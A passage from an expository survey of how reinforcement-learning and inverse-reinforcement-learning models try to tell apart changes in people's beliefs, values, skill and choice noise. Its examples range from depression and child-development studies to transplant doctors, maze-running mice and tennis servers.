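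The evidence from group comparisons is weaker. A model in which depressed people differed from others in ρ did much better than one in which they differed in α, but neither clearly beat a model with no difference at all. The estimates of ρ and α were also negatively correlated (−0.41), partly because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. To check whether this correlation could have produced the main result, Huys and colleagues simulated the whole data set 70 times and repeated the analysis. The link between anhedonia and ρ usually reappeared (median p = 0.04), and no link appeared for α (median p = 0.71).

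None of this separates ρ from β. Huys and colleagues left β out of their model and point out that it could replace ρ exactly. They found that anhedonia is associated with a lower product of the two, so people with anhedonia may value the rewards less or may follow their expectations less closely. The model also has a number for how strongly a participant follows the instruction to report the correct mouth. General carelessness should lower that number too, so comparing it with the product might help, but only if carelessness affects both in the same way.

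Later studies have not settled on one explanation. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* found nearly the reverse of the 2013 result. Among depressed participants, greater anhedonia was associated with a lower learning rate (a regression coefficient of −0.14) and *higher* sensitivity to outcomes (0.18). Neither association held when the analysis included people without depression. *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations About the Statistics* supports an explanation based on beliefs instead. People with more anhedonia began the task expecting its rules to change less often. This difference accounted for about 4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Someone who expects stable rules has good reason to adjust only a little after any one surprise, so a low learning rate needn't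 mean that she learns badly. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* found that people with more anhedonic traits did not perform worse.

*Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) combined 27 studies with 3,085 participants, 1,242 of them patients. In a conventional meta-analysis of the published estimates, patients had a lower β than controls, by 0.215 standard deviations, and their learning rates didn't differ significantly. Because the studies had used different tasks and models, Pike and Robinson also used each participant's published parameters to simulate that person's choices on five standard tasks, then fitted the same set of models to all the simulated choices.

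The difference in β fell almost to zero (0.003), and patients now appeared to learn faster from punishments, by 0.107 standard deviations. Pike and Robinson tentatively concluded that patients don't dislike bad outcomes more than other people do but change their behavior more after them, and that therapists should therefore work on the reaction rather than the dislike. A tenth of a standard deviation is a small difference to support these conclusions. The reported interval, 0.107 to 0.108, is narrow because it is based on millions of simulated data points, so it is a poor guide to how well the 1,242 patients represent patients in general. Pike and Robinson also acknowledge that β mixes noise, exploration and sensitivity to outcomes, and that their procedure was worse at recovering differences in sensitivity.

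### Do children care less about reward, or choose more randomly?

Researchers have used the same models to study what changes as people grow up. *Expecting the unexpected* (Topel, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that compared adolescents with other age groups. For tasks whose odds stayed the same, four studies found lower learning rates in adolescents than in adults, five found that learning rates fell with age, and two found no difference. The findings on β agree more closely. In seven studies older participants chose more consistently, with two exceptions.

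Two other studies in the review used a reward sensitivity parameter where the rest used β. In one, with 61 people aged 8 to 25, sensitivity to reinforcement rose with age. In the other, with 95 people aged 12 to 45, adults were more sensitive to rewards than adolescents. These may well be the same change that appears in the other studies as a change in β, which would suggest that children want rewards as much as adults do but pursue them more haphazardly. Whether growing up looks like a change in competence or a change in values depends here on which parameter the researchers left out of the model.

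In *Hippocampus and striatum show distinct contributions to longitudinal changes in value-based learning*, Falck, Zhang and colleagues tested the same children at age 6 or 7 and again two years later. The children learned which of two lollipops went with each cue, and the better choice won 87.5% of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 70% to 80%, their average learning rate from 0.02 to 0.05, and their average β from about 15 to 16. The study also tested whether waiting five seconds for feedback made a difference. The best-fitting model had separate β's for immediate and delayed feedback. A model with separate ρ's fit almost as well, and the difference (2.93 points on a measure of fit) was about the size of its standard error (2.92). If Q starts at zero, the two models are mathematically equivalent, and any difference in fit comes from technical choices such as the limits set on each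 parameter.

The best learning rate differs from task to task, and people may get closer to it as they mature. Falck and colleagues, citing a 2019 review by Nussenbaum and Hartley, mention this as a possible reason for the conflicting learning rates. If it is right, there is no reason to expect learning rates to consistently rise or consistently fall as people mature.

*The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) supports this. In the study, 291 people aged 8 to 30 played three learning games in one session. In the first, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. In the second, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the right box sometimes switched. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture. Their average learning rates after good outcomes were 0.22,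 0.77 and 0.07, respectively. These rates varied more between games than between people.

How people compared with one another carried over a little better. With age taken into account, someone who was one standard deviation noisier than average in the butterfly game was 0.28 standard deviations noisier in the box game and 0.19 noisier in the button game. The corresponding figures for learning from good outcomes were 0.13 and 0.23. Neither measure had a statistically significant relationship with itself between the box and button games.

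The learning rate for *bad* outcomes even developed in opposite directions in the two games. It was lowest at around 13 to 15 in the box game, but rose until early adulthood in the button game. Eckstein and colleagues attribute this to what a bad outcome meant in each game. The right box was empty a quarter of the time, so one empty box was a poor reason to switch, whereas a wrong button stayed wrong. A person's learning rate may therefore change between spring and autumn because she faces a different problem, or believes she does, even if her ability to learn is the same.

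### What response times add

Psychologists have also used the time a person takes over each choice to distinguish between explanations that they couldn't tell apart from choices alone. Suppose she has to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. In a *drift-diffusion model*, she adds up noisy evidence as it comes in. The total fluctuates randomly but moves towards the correct answer at an average speed v, and she answers when it reaches one of two boundaries a distance a apart. The speed v reflects how good she is at the task, or how easy it is, and a reflects how cautious she is. A third number is the time she needs to see the dots and press the key.

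If the total starts midway between the boundaries and the noise is set to one unit, then

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−va))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × (1 − exp(−va)) / (1 + exp(−va))

Accuracy depends only on the product of v and a, much as choices between slot machines depend only on the product of β and ρ. A person with v = 2 and a = 1 is right 88% of the time, and so is a person with v = 1 and a = 2, but the first takes 0.19 seconds on average to decide and the second takes 0.76. Someone who went from the first pair of values to the second would have become worse at the task (lower v) and more careful about it (higher a), and an observer who looked only at accuracy would not notice either change.

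The model can also represent a prior leaning, as a starting point closer to one boundary. She then gives that answer more often and faster. The starting point doesn't show whether the leaning is a belief or a value. She may think most of the clouds go left, or she may earn more for a correct "left", as participants in the mouth experiment earned more on one key. Also, v measures the strength of the evidence only relative to the noise. If the noise, v and a all doubled, her answers and response times would stay the same.

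The simplest version of the model wrongly predicts that errors take just as long as correct answers (Heathcote and Matzke, 2022). Researchers fixed this by letting quantities such as the speed and the starting point vary from trial to trial, usually following a standard distribution such as the normal.

### Can such a model fit anything?

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) proved in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* that the models can match any pattern of choices and response times if the form of this variation is not restricted.

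The reason is easiest to see in a related model, the *linear ballistic accumulator*. Each possible answer has a total that rises at a constant speed within a trial, though the speed varies between trials. The model gives the answer whose total reaches a threshold first. If the threshold is 1 and she answered "left" after 0.5 seconds, the left total could have risen at 2 units per second and the right total at 1. If she answered "right" after 0.8 seconds, the right total could have risen at 1.25 and the left one more slowly. Choosing speeds this way for every trial gives a distribution of speeds that exactly reproduces any record of answers and times.

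The model would have worked just as well with a threshold of 2 and all the speeds doubled. So if she becomes slower and more accurate between spring and autumn, we can keep her caution fixed and attribute the whole change to the speeds, much as Armstrong and Mindermann could keep a person's values fixed and attribute everything to the planner.

Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown, in *The Falsifiability of Actual Decision-Making Models*, replied in the same year that it is unsurprising that a model with infinitely flexible distributions can fit anything, and that this is why nobody had proposed one in over fifty years. They also rejected the conclusion that existing models succeed because of their distributional assumptions. In another reply, Philip Smith, Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon objected that the proof in effect removes the random wandering within each trial, and that a model without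 that wandering is no longer a diffusion model.

The replies are right that the models psychologists use can fail, but they can fail only because researchers limit how the speeds may vary. Those limits also affect how much of a change the models attribute to ability and how much to caution. If researchers choose a normal distribution mainly because it is convenient, no evidence supports the part of that split that depends on the choice.

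The blinded test in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* gives a better idea of how much this matters in practice. Experimenters produced 14 data sets, each comparing two conditions they had manipulated. Seventeen teams of researchers, who didn't know what the manipulations were, then had to infer from the data which aspect of people's behavior had changed. The teams used many different models and mostly reached similar conclusions, although their choice of method made some difference. Many of the simpler methods did as well as the complex ones. This is encouraging, but such a test has to assume that each manipulation had only its intended effect, for instance that urging people to hurry makes them less cautious without changing their ability.

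### Testing a model on simulated people

Nobody knows a real participant's true parameters, so researchers check their methods on simulated participants whose parameters they have chosen. Wilson and Collins (2019) give advice on such checks in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. The most common check is *parameter recovery*. In the example from *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, a computer simulates the choices of a player with α = 0.2 and β = 3. The researcher then fits the model to those choices and sees whether the estimates are close to 0.2 and 3. She repeats this for many other values.

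Parameter recovery is good at exposing models whose parameters can't be identified from the data. If a researcher simulates a player with ρ = 2 and β = 1.5 and tries to estimate both, every pair whose product is 3 fits equally well, so the estimates could be any of those pairs unless another assumption constrains them. The usual remedy is to fix ρ at 1 and estimate only β. Recovery then works well because every simulated player also has a ρ of 1, but real people may have other values. Recovery shows that a model is consistent with itself "whether or not the model is reflective of reality", as *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* puts it.

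A good result may also hold only for the values that the researchers simulated. The supplement to the study of young children, *Longitudinal Changes in Value-based Learning in Middle Childhood*, describes a recovery test with 1,000 simulated data sets. The true and estimated values correlated at 0.85 for the learning rate and at 0.75 to 0.77 for β. But the simulated learning rates averaged 0.5, while the children's averaged 0.02 and 0.05, and no child's was above 0.22. At a learning rate of 0.02, an expectation moves less than halfway to its final level in 30 outcomes. Early in learning, a child with a low α and a high β chooses much like one with a higher α and a lower β, so α and β are hardest to separate at low learning rates like the children's.

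Eckstein and colleagues ran a stricter version of the test. They simulated players who kept the same parameters in all three games, then ran the full analysis on the simulated data. It detected the match every time, so noisy estimation can't fully explain why real people's parameters carried over so poorly. Although the parameters could be recovered, in people they didn't measure a single trait that stays stable across games.

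Recovery also cannot show that a model attributes a change to the right cause. Suppose a woman plays new slot machines in spring and again in autumn. Her β is 1.5 both times, but her ρ falls from 2 to 1 over the summer because she has lost interest in money. A psychologist who has fixed ρ at 1 will estimate that her β fell from 3 to 1.5 and wrongly conclude that she has become careless, even though his model passed its recovery test and predicts her choices as well as the true model does.

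## Can a learner be told apart from someone whose values are changing?

In the slot-machine experiments, the psychologist knows what each machine paid, so he can work out what the player has learned. Outside the laboratory, an observer usually sees only the choices. A film service records which films a viewer watches but not how much she enjoys them. If she watches mostly comedies in spring and mostly thrillers by autumn, she may have discovered that she likes thrillers, or her taste may have changed.

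*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) asks how much such an observer can infer. In one example, a viewer tries a range of genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. Her reward function R* is fixed, but she doesn't know it in advance. Each evening she picks a genre and finds out how rewarding it is. The observer sees her choice but not the reward, and guesses the whole reward function again each evening. Most IRL methods instead assume that the person already knows what she wants and chooses nearly as well as she could.

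### What a learner's choices reveal

The observer has to assume something about how she learns, and the theorems cover two possibilities. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Her regret is the total reward she loses over T evenings by not watching her best genre every time. A *no-regret* learner keeps this total below some f(T) that grows more slowly than T, so her average loss per evening shrinks towards zero. If f(T) is √T, she loses at most 10 over 100 evenings and at most 100 over 10,000.

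A *Boltzmann* learner chooses by softmax, using her current estimates of the rewards and a fixed inverse temperature β. Her estimates approach the true rewards, in the sense that the largest error in her estimates each evening, summed over T evenings, stays below a bound f(T) that grows more slowly than T.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues score the observer's guesses in three ways. Suppose thrillers are worth 0.9 to the viewer and comedies 0.6, and the observer guesses 1 and 0. The *best-response distance* is the reward the viewer would lose by watching whatever the guess ranks highest. Here it is zero, because thrillers are her best genre. The *KL divergence*, Σ q(a) × log(q(a)/p(a)), compares the softmax probabilities that follow from the guess, q, with those that follow from the truth, p. With β = 1, the guess implies that she would choose thrillers 73% of the time and the truth implies 57%,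 which gives a divergence of 0.05. The strictest score is the largest error in any single reward, which is 0.6 here because the observer guessed 0 for comedies.

| Learner | Find the best genre | Match the softmax probabilities | Recover the size of every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Possible, with total error at most 1 + f(T) | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann | Open | Open | Possible, by averaging |

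"Impossible" means that for any method of guessing, some learner makes the total error grow in proportion to T, so the guesses never improve on average. The same pattern holds when choices lead to new situations, except that the 1 in the first cell becomes the number of situations.

The positive result for no-regret learners has a short proof. Each evening, the observer guesses that the genre the viewer watched the night before is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Someone who followed these guesses would copy the viewer's choices one evening late. He would lose at most 1 on the first evening, when there is nothing to copy, and after that no more than the viewer lost, which is at most f(T). The guarantee holds, but the observer has learned only to imitate the viewer.

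To see why he can't do better, suppose she watches thrillers every evening from the start. Thrillers might be worth 1 to her and comedies 0, or both might be worth 0.5. She has no regret in either case. The value of each genre differs by 0.5 between the two cases, so any guess is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Over T evenings, the total error is therefore at least T/4 in one of the two cases. The softmax probabilities also differ (73% and 50% for thrillers when β is 1), so no guess can be close to both.

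A Boltzmann learner reveals more because she never quite stops choosing the genres she likes less. The observer counts how often she has chosen each genre so far and works backwards through the softmax formula. With two genres, his estimate of how much more she likes thrillers is

(1/β) × log(share of thrillers / share of comedies)

He has to know β. He can recover only differences between rewards, so the theorem assumes their sum is fixed. His error comes partly from chance in her choices and partly from her own early mistakes, which remain in the average. Both parts shrink with time. If f(T) grows like √T, his total error grows only slightly faster than √T. The bound is weak when she rarely chooses some genre, and it applies only once she has tried them all.

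The two conjectures are that the KL error for a Boltzmann learner can also be kept to roughly √T, both for isolated choices and for choices that lead to new situations. If they are true, a guarantee about her best genre would follow. Averaging already gives a weaker guarantee. If every estimate is within e of the truth, the genre that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best one.

### Two viewers with the same list of films

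All these theorems assume that the viewer's true rewards stay the same, so we can't use them to test whether she was learning in the first place. Suppose two viewers, Mia and Ruth, both choose by softmax with β = 1. Mia has always enjoyed thrillers 2 units more than comedies, but at first she expects to enjoy them 2 units less. On evening t, she estimates the advantage of thrillers at 2 − 4/√t. Ruth always knows exactly what she enjoys, but her taste changes. On the first evening she enjoys comedies 2 units more than thrillers, and on evening t the true advantage of thrillers is 2 − 4/√t.

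| Evening | Mia's estimate, or Ruth's taste | Chance of a thriller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 400 | 1.8 | 86% |

Each woman's choice depends only on the number in the middle column, so any list of films is exactly as likely to come from Mia as from Ruth.

A real learner's estimates depend on experience rather than a timetable, but this doesn't let us tell her apart from someone whose values are changing. Mia would learn about thrillers mainly by watching them, so her estimate should rise after a good thriller and stay the same after a comedy. Her values could follow the same pattern, since people can also acquire a taste by exposure. For any learner, however complicated, we can imagine a second person whose values after any series of evenings equal what the learner's estimates would have been, so the two will always make the same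 choices.

If the observer uses averaging, he will estimate the advantage of thrillers at about 1.2 after 100 evenings and 1.9 after 10,000, ignoring random variation. His estimate approaches 2, which is correct for both Mia and Ruth's later taste, so it hardly matters which woman he is watching when he recommends tomorrow's film. It would have mattered in the first week, when an assistant who insisted on thrillers would have helped Mia but spoiled Ruth's evenings.

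The assumption that rules Ruth out is that estimates converge on a fixed truth at a certain speed. Suppose a third viewer chooses comedies 88% of the time for 100 evenings and thrillers 88% of the time for the next 100. She may always have loved thrillers and been slow to find out. If the two rewards sum to zero, her estimate of each genre's reward was then off by 2 on each of the first 100 evenings, for a total error of 200. An observer who assumes that the total error after T evenings is at most f(T) = 4√T allows only 40 after 100 evenings. No other fixed reward function fits her choices either, so he must conclude that her values changed or that his assumption is wrong. If he instead assumes that f(T) = 20√T, the limit is exactly 200, and she could be a slow learner whose values never changed.

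Both limits grow like √T and differ only in a constant, which the observer can't work out from her choices. If he assumes only that f(T) grows more slowly than T, no finite list of films can rule out learning, because she might be a slow learner who will choose perfectly from tomorrow. Averaging can also mislead him. If her values did change, he will find equal shares of comedies and thrillers after 200 evenings and infer that she is indifferent, although she had a preference every evening.

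### Helping someone who is still finding out

Earlier work on learners also held their values fixed, usually because its purpose was to help them. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) imagined a person playing slot machines through a robot. She asks for a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only she sees the payout. If she knows which machine is best and only occasionally asks for the wrong one, the robot can play the one she has requested most often and will make only finitely many mistakes on average.

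The same robot can fail a learner permanently. Suppose a viewer always requests the genre with the best record so far. She already knows how much she likes comedies, and she tries one thriller, which happens to be bad. She goes back to comedies, the robot keeps serving them, and neither ever finds out that most thrillers are better than comedies. Chan and colleagues show that a robot can avoid this by occasionally serving each genre unasked, and doing so less often over time, provided that she requests the genre with the best record more often than any other.

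Some poor learners are easy to help. A person who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" asks for the same machine again after a win and a different one after a loss. She never settles on the best machine, but each request reveals whether the last play won, so a robot that knows her rule can learn as much as if it saw the results. In simulations with four machines and 50 plays, such a player with a robot's help averaged 3.5 fewer wins than someone who always played the best machine, compared with 3.2 fewer for the best unaided learner.

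But the robot has to assume the right learning rule. One simulated person chose the machine with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. A robot that modeled her correctly raised her winnings by 2.13. A robot that modeled her with another common learning rule lowered them by 2.18, and one that assumed she already knew what she wanted lowered them by 3.95. None of the robots allowed for a change in her values. If a "win-stay, lose-shift" player changed machines because she no longer liked the first one's prizes, the robot would wrongly infer that she had just lost.

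Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assumed only that the learner's policy improves over time. If every change in her behavior is an improvement by the same standard, the changes are evidence of what that standard is. Their observer could recover a reward function by watching a learner, then use it to outperform her. On this assumption, a viewer's drift from comedies to thrillers means that thrillers were better for her all along. If she later drifted all the way back, the two changes couldn't both be improvements, so the assumption would be false. A drift in only one direction can't show that the assumption is false in this way.

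### Did transplant doctors change their beliefs or their goals?

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) tries to describe the change itself. It studies American records of liver transplants from 1995 to 2020, in which doctors matched each available organ with a patient on the waiting list. In its model, doctors weigh eight features of the patient and the organ, such as age and blood-test results, and choose by softmax. The weights represent doctors' current beliefs about how much each feature contributes to a good outcome. One version updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule. A more flexible version lets them follow a random walk, in which each new set of weights equals the last plus a small random step.

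In the flexible version, INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, was the least important feature in 2000. Its weight increased greatly after 2002, when an official score for the severity of liver disease, based partly on INR, came into use. The weight fell as doctors made more exceptions to the score, and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The algorithm had no information about any of these events, so the match is good evidence that it detects real changes in practice.

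The evidence that beliefs changed is much weaker. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, suggest applying their method to the same kind of organ-allocation data to recover the decision-makers' "latent goals". Their method also uses softmax choice and weights that follow a random walk, but they interpret the weights as rewards. For one-off choices with known features, the two models are nearly the same except for the name given to the weights. A third explanation is that only the rules changed, since doctors who follow an official score may have kept the same goals and the same beliefs about livers.

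Hüyük and colleagues also tested their method on seven kinds of simulated doctor, and the flexible version estimated the weights more accurately than fixed-reward IRL for every kind. But every simulated doctor had a fixed goal, so the test couldn't show whether the method would detect a change of goals. They warn that the method only describes how people are effectively behaving, and they don't claim that it identifies anyone's real intentions.

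### Mice that want water, then home

Ashwood and colleagues designed their method for animals, whose wants can change within minutes. They used seven-hour recordings of mice running freely through a dark maze with 127 junctions and dead ends. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink at one dead end. The model describes a mouse's reward as a mixture of a few "goal maps", each of which gives a value to every place in the maze. The mixture can change from second to second.

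For the thirsty mice, the method found one map that valued the water and another that valued the entrance, where the mice lived. On a typical trip, water was the most rewarding place at first, but home overtook it after about six seconds. For ten other mice, which weren't thirsty and had no water in the maze, the method found an "explore" map instead of the water map. For both groups, the changing rewards were much better than any fixed reward function at predicting trips that the researchers had held back.

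In the model, every change in a mouse's behavior within a trip is a change in reward, including changes in how carefully it chooses. The model has no separate inverse temperature, because larger weights already make choices more consistent. A mouse that got tired and began to take wrong turns would therefore seem to care less about where it was going. The researchers also kept only trips that resembled one another, which happened to remove roughly the first 25 trips of each mouse and so kept learning out of the data. They considered this an advantage, since they weren't trying to study learning. Selecting trips this way makes it more plausible that changes in the remaining ones reflect reward, but the model itself can't be used to distinguish learning from a change in reward.

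Later methods divide behavior into modes, each with its own reward function. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, which covers the same maze, names two of its modes "thirsty" and "tired". In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed much longer stretches of the recordings, 238 sequences of 500 steps each, and found three modes: water, home and explore. The rewards in these modes can depend on where the mouse has just been, which improved predictions on held-out sequences. Ke, Wu and colleagues assume that the mice act optimally for whatever they currently want, because the mice had learned the direct route to the water within the first hour.

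One of their results shows how knowledge can end up in the reward function. In the explore mode, a mouse at the water port gets an inferred reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. But the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that has just had a drink may want more and leave because it knows none is coming yet. If the port began to flow continuously and the mouse noticed, it might well stay, but the inferred reward would still predict that it leaves.

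Ke and colleagues also compared inferred rewards with dopamine levels in mice wandering around an empty arena. The correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 across five modes. This gives some support for calling the inferred quantity a reward in two modes, but very little in the other three.

### The fewest changes of value

If rewards can change at every step, the observer's problem becomes even less determined. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that any changing softmax policy πₜ fits every reward function of the form

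rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + νₜ(s) − γ × E[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

where γ is the discount factor and νₜ can be any function that assigns a number to each state at each time, with ν set to zero after the last step. This is the ambiguity of the woman deciding whether to train, except that the observer now has a new function to choose at every step. Among all the sequences of rewards that fit, their algorithm finds one with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the end, extends each period for as long as a single reward function can explain it, and starts a new period when none can. They prove that no other sequence has fewer changes.

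They tested the algorithm on simulated agents in a small grid whose rewards changed five times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes at the right times. With a policy estimated from observed runs, it needed 8 million runs to do as well. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million runs and 1.1 with 200,000. With little data, this approach makes values look more stable than they are.

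With perfect data, the algorithm can make a person's values look far less stable than they are. Mia's values never change, but her chance of choosing a thriller is different every evening. Since the algorithm can't represent learning, it would need a new reward function every evening after the first, or 99 changes in 100 evenings. An observer who allowed for learning could explain the same evenings with a single reward function.

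Another method from Shehab and colleagues builds the changing rewards from a small number of shared maps, much as Ashwood and colleagues do. The rewards it inferred predicted how simulated agents would move through altered grids almost as well as the true rewards did, and better than those from Ashwood and colleagues' method. This is a harder test than predicting more of the same behavior, and it suggests that the inferred rewards were close to right. But these agents always knew the layout of the grid, so only what they wanted could change over time.

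*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) allows for an agent that is learning while its rewards change. The agent learns by gradient steps, small moves in the direction that currently increases its reward fastest, and its reward function jumps from time to time. The observer's algorithm keeps updating at a constant rate, so it can follow the jumps. If the agent really learns this way, its current behavior mostly reflects its past rewards, while the direction in which that behavior is changing reflects its present ones. A viewer who still watches mostly comedies but adds a few more thrillers each week would now prefer thrillers but not have finished adjusting.

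This works only if the viewer's steps lead towards what she actually values. If she is adding thrillers because of misleading reviews, her steps reflect a false belief, but the algorithm will infer that her rewards have changed.

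## What extra observations make the answer identifiable?

A new figure for the risk of a crash distinguished between the explanations for why the commuter cycles less, which observing any number of ordinary autumn mornings could not do. Economists and computer scientists have proved several similar results, in which another kind of observation determines what a person believes or wants. Each result assumes that something about the person stays the same or is already known.

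### New information

Suppose the commuter, who now cycles on 20% of days, reads and trusts a report that puts the chance of a crash at 0.1, the same chance she believed in spring. If over the summer she had come to think a crash was more likely, cycling is again worth 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 2 to her, and she goes back to cycling on 80% of days. If she had instead come to dread a crash more, she already believed the report's figure, so cycling is still worth 3 − 0.1 × 50 = −2 to her, and she stays at 20%.

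A bad knee would also leave her at 20%, so one report isn't enough. Suppose many commuters just like her each read a report with a different figure.

| What changed over the summer | Told 0.5 | Told 0.1 | Told 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values: she dreads a crash more | 0% | 20% | 59% |
| Beliefs: she thinks a crash likelier | 20% | 80% | 85% |
| Skill: each ride now hurts | 2% | 20% | 26% |

In each row, an observer can measure her belief by finding the reported figure that leaves her at 20%, because that is the figure she already believed. He can measure her dread, L, by how much the reports move her. As the reported figure rises from 0.05 to 0.1, the worth of cycling falls by 2.5 in the first row, so L is 50. It falls by 0.5 in the other two, so L is 10. The remainder is the pleasure of riding minus any pain, which is 3 in the first two rows and −1 in the third. To tell a sore knee from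 a loss of pleasure, he could offer her a painkiller, if it would affect only the knee.

An observer can still measure beliefs when commuters partly distrust the reports. If they move only halfway towards any figure they read, someone who already believed 0.5 still doesn't react to a report of 0.5. But an observer who assumed full trust would get their values wrong. The commuter in the second row would settle on 0.3 and ride on 50% of days if told 0.1, and would settle on 0.275 and ride on 54% if told 0.05. The observer would conclude that her dread of a crash had halved and that her pleasure in riding had fallen from 3 to 0.5.

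Reports can also change feelings. Suppose a report lowers her estimate from 0.5 to 0.1, but its description of the injuries raises L from 10 to 50. She stays at 20%, and the observer wrongly concludes that she had believed 0.1 all along.

People usually have to weigh evidence, such as a weather forecast, themselves. Karni proved that watching how someone responds to a given piece of evidence doesn't separate her beliefs from her state-dependent utilities. But Lu (2019) showed in *Bayesian Identification* that how often she makes each choice can separate the two, if the observer sees these frequencies under two "informational treatments", one strictly more informative than the other.

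The stallholder's choices in the earlier example fitted two descriptions. In one, she gave rain a 50% chance. In the other, she gave it an 80% chance but valued money a quarter as much on wet days as on dry ones. Suppose she sometimes hears a forecast. Forecasts of rain and sun are equally common, and each is twice as common before the weather it predicts as before the other kind. A Bayesian's updated probabilities should average out to her original one, since otherwise she would know in advance which way the evidence would move her on average. Under the first description, her probability of rain moves to 67% or 33%, which averages 50%. Under the second, it moves to 89% or 67%, which averages 78% instead of 80%, so only the first description fits.

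This reasoning requires her to be right about how often each forecast comes. If she really gave rain an 80% chance, she would expect 60% of forecasts to be for rain. If only half of them were for rain, her choices would be the same as before, and the observer would wrongly infer that she had initially given rain a 50% chance. Lu also proved that one treatment is enough if the observer knows how the signals relate to the states. In this example, forecasts of that reliability predict rain half the time only if it rains half the time.

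UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* suggests using the method to study discrimination. A manager may reject minority applicants because he thinks they are less qualified or because he doesn't want to work with them. If his firm introduces a test for applicants, the scores should change his beliefs but not his tastes, so his hiring should respond differently in the two cases. However, a manager who dislikes a group may dismiss its members' good scores, in which case his tastes would affect how he uses the evidence.

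### A change in what actions lead to

In the example of the woman who decides each evening whether to train, even an observer who knew her beliefs and her patience couldn't tell whether she wanted to be fit or enjoyed training for its own sake. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for a softmax chooser, observing a second policy can remove this ambiguity. The second policy has to come from the same rewards, but with a different discount rate or in an environment where actions have sufficiently different effects. The two policies then determine the rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them.

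Suppose the woman starts taking a medicine that makes her fitness come and go at random, whether or not she trains, and she knows this. Her choice now depends only on what training is worth in itself. If she drops from training on 88% of days to 5%, training in itself is worth 3 less than resting. Before the medicine, training was worth 2 more than resting when its effect on fitness was included, so the difference of 5 must have been the discounted value of being fit the next day. Her discount factor is ½, so a fit day is worth 10 to her. If she instead continues at 88%, training in itself is worth 2 more than resting and fitness is worth nothing to her.

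With more states the observer has to solve a system of equations, which gives a unique answer only if the environments differ in the right way. Write β₁ and β₂ for the discount factors, and E₁ and E₂ for averages over the next states in each environment. Cao and colleagues call the environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w₁(s) − β₁ × E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − β₂ × E₂[w₂(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w₁ or w₂ is the same in all states. The two sides are the changes that reward shaping makes in the two environments. If the same change is possible in both, two different reward functions predict the same behavior in both, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. There is one equation for each action in each state, and two unknowns for each state, so with several actions there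 are usually enough equations.

A small difference between environments can make the answer identifiable in theory but take too much data to detect in practice. Suppose the medicine only lowers the chance that training works from 100% to 98%. The woman who wants to be fit now trains on 87.0% of days and the woman who enjoys training on 88.1%. An observer would need more than ten years of evenings to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies don't cause large errors in the rewards.

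A known end date can substitute for a second environment. On the last evening, when being fit tomorrow no longer matters, the woman trains only if she likes training. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this to work: rewards must not change as the end approaches, the observer must know what the person receives at the end, and the person's actions must lead to sufficiently varied histories.

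*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the two-environment result to several people with the same rewards, and to one person in an environment that changes over time. It also proves that we can't always infer from someone's behavior how much they value things they cannot influence. The woman can't affect the weather, for example, so we may not be able to tell from her training how much she enjoys a sunny day.

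The observer could draw the wrong conclusion if the medicine also changed how much a woman enjoyed training, or if she didn't know that training had stopped working. The medicine could make training unpleasant for the woman who had enjoyed it, lowering its worth to her from 2 to −3. Her chance of training would then drop to 5%, and the observer would conclude that she had always trained to be fit. If the other woman, who did train to be fit, didn't know that training had stopped working, her chance of training would stay at 88%, and he would conclude that she enjoyed it.

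### When the goal is known

In some activities, an observer can assume what people want and use their choices to infer their beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assumed that professional servers want only to win. They used records of professional matches to estimate how often serves to the left, to the right and at the receiver's body land in, and how often the server wins the point when they do. They also fitted models in which servers choose the direction that looks best given their own estimates of these chances, which may be wrong.

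The servers could have done much better. Anderson and colleagues calculated that choosing the best serve directions would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, at least until Djokovic adapted. They blame the shortfall mainly on servers' wrong beliefs about both players' strengths and weaknesses, not on an inability to choose well given those beliefs.

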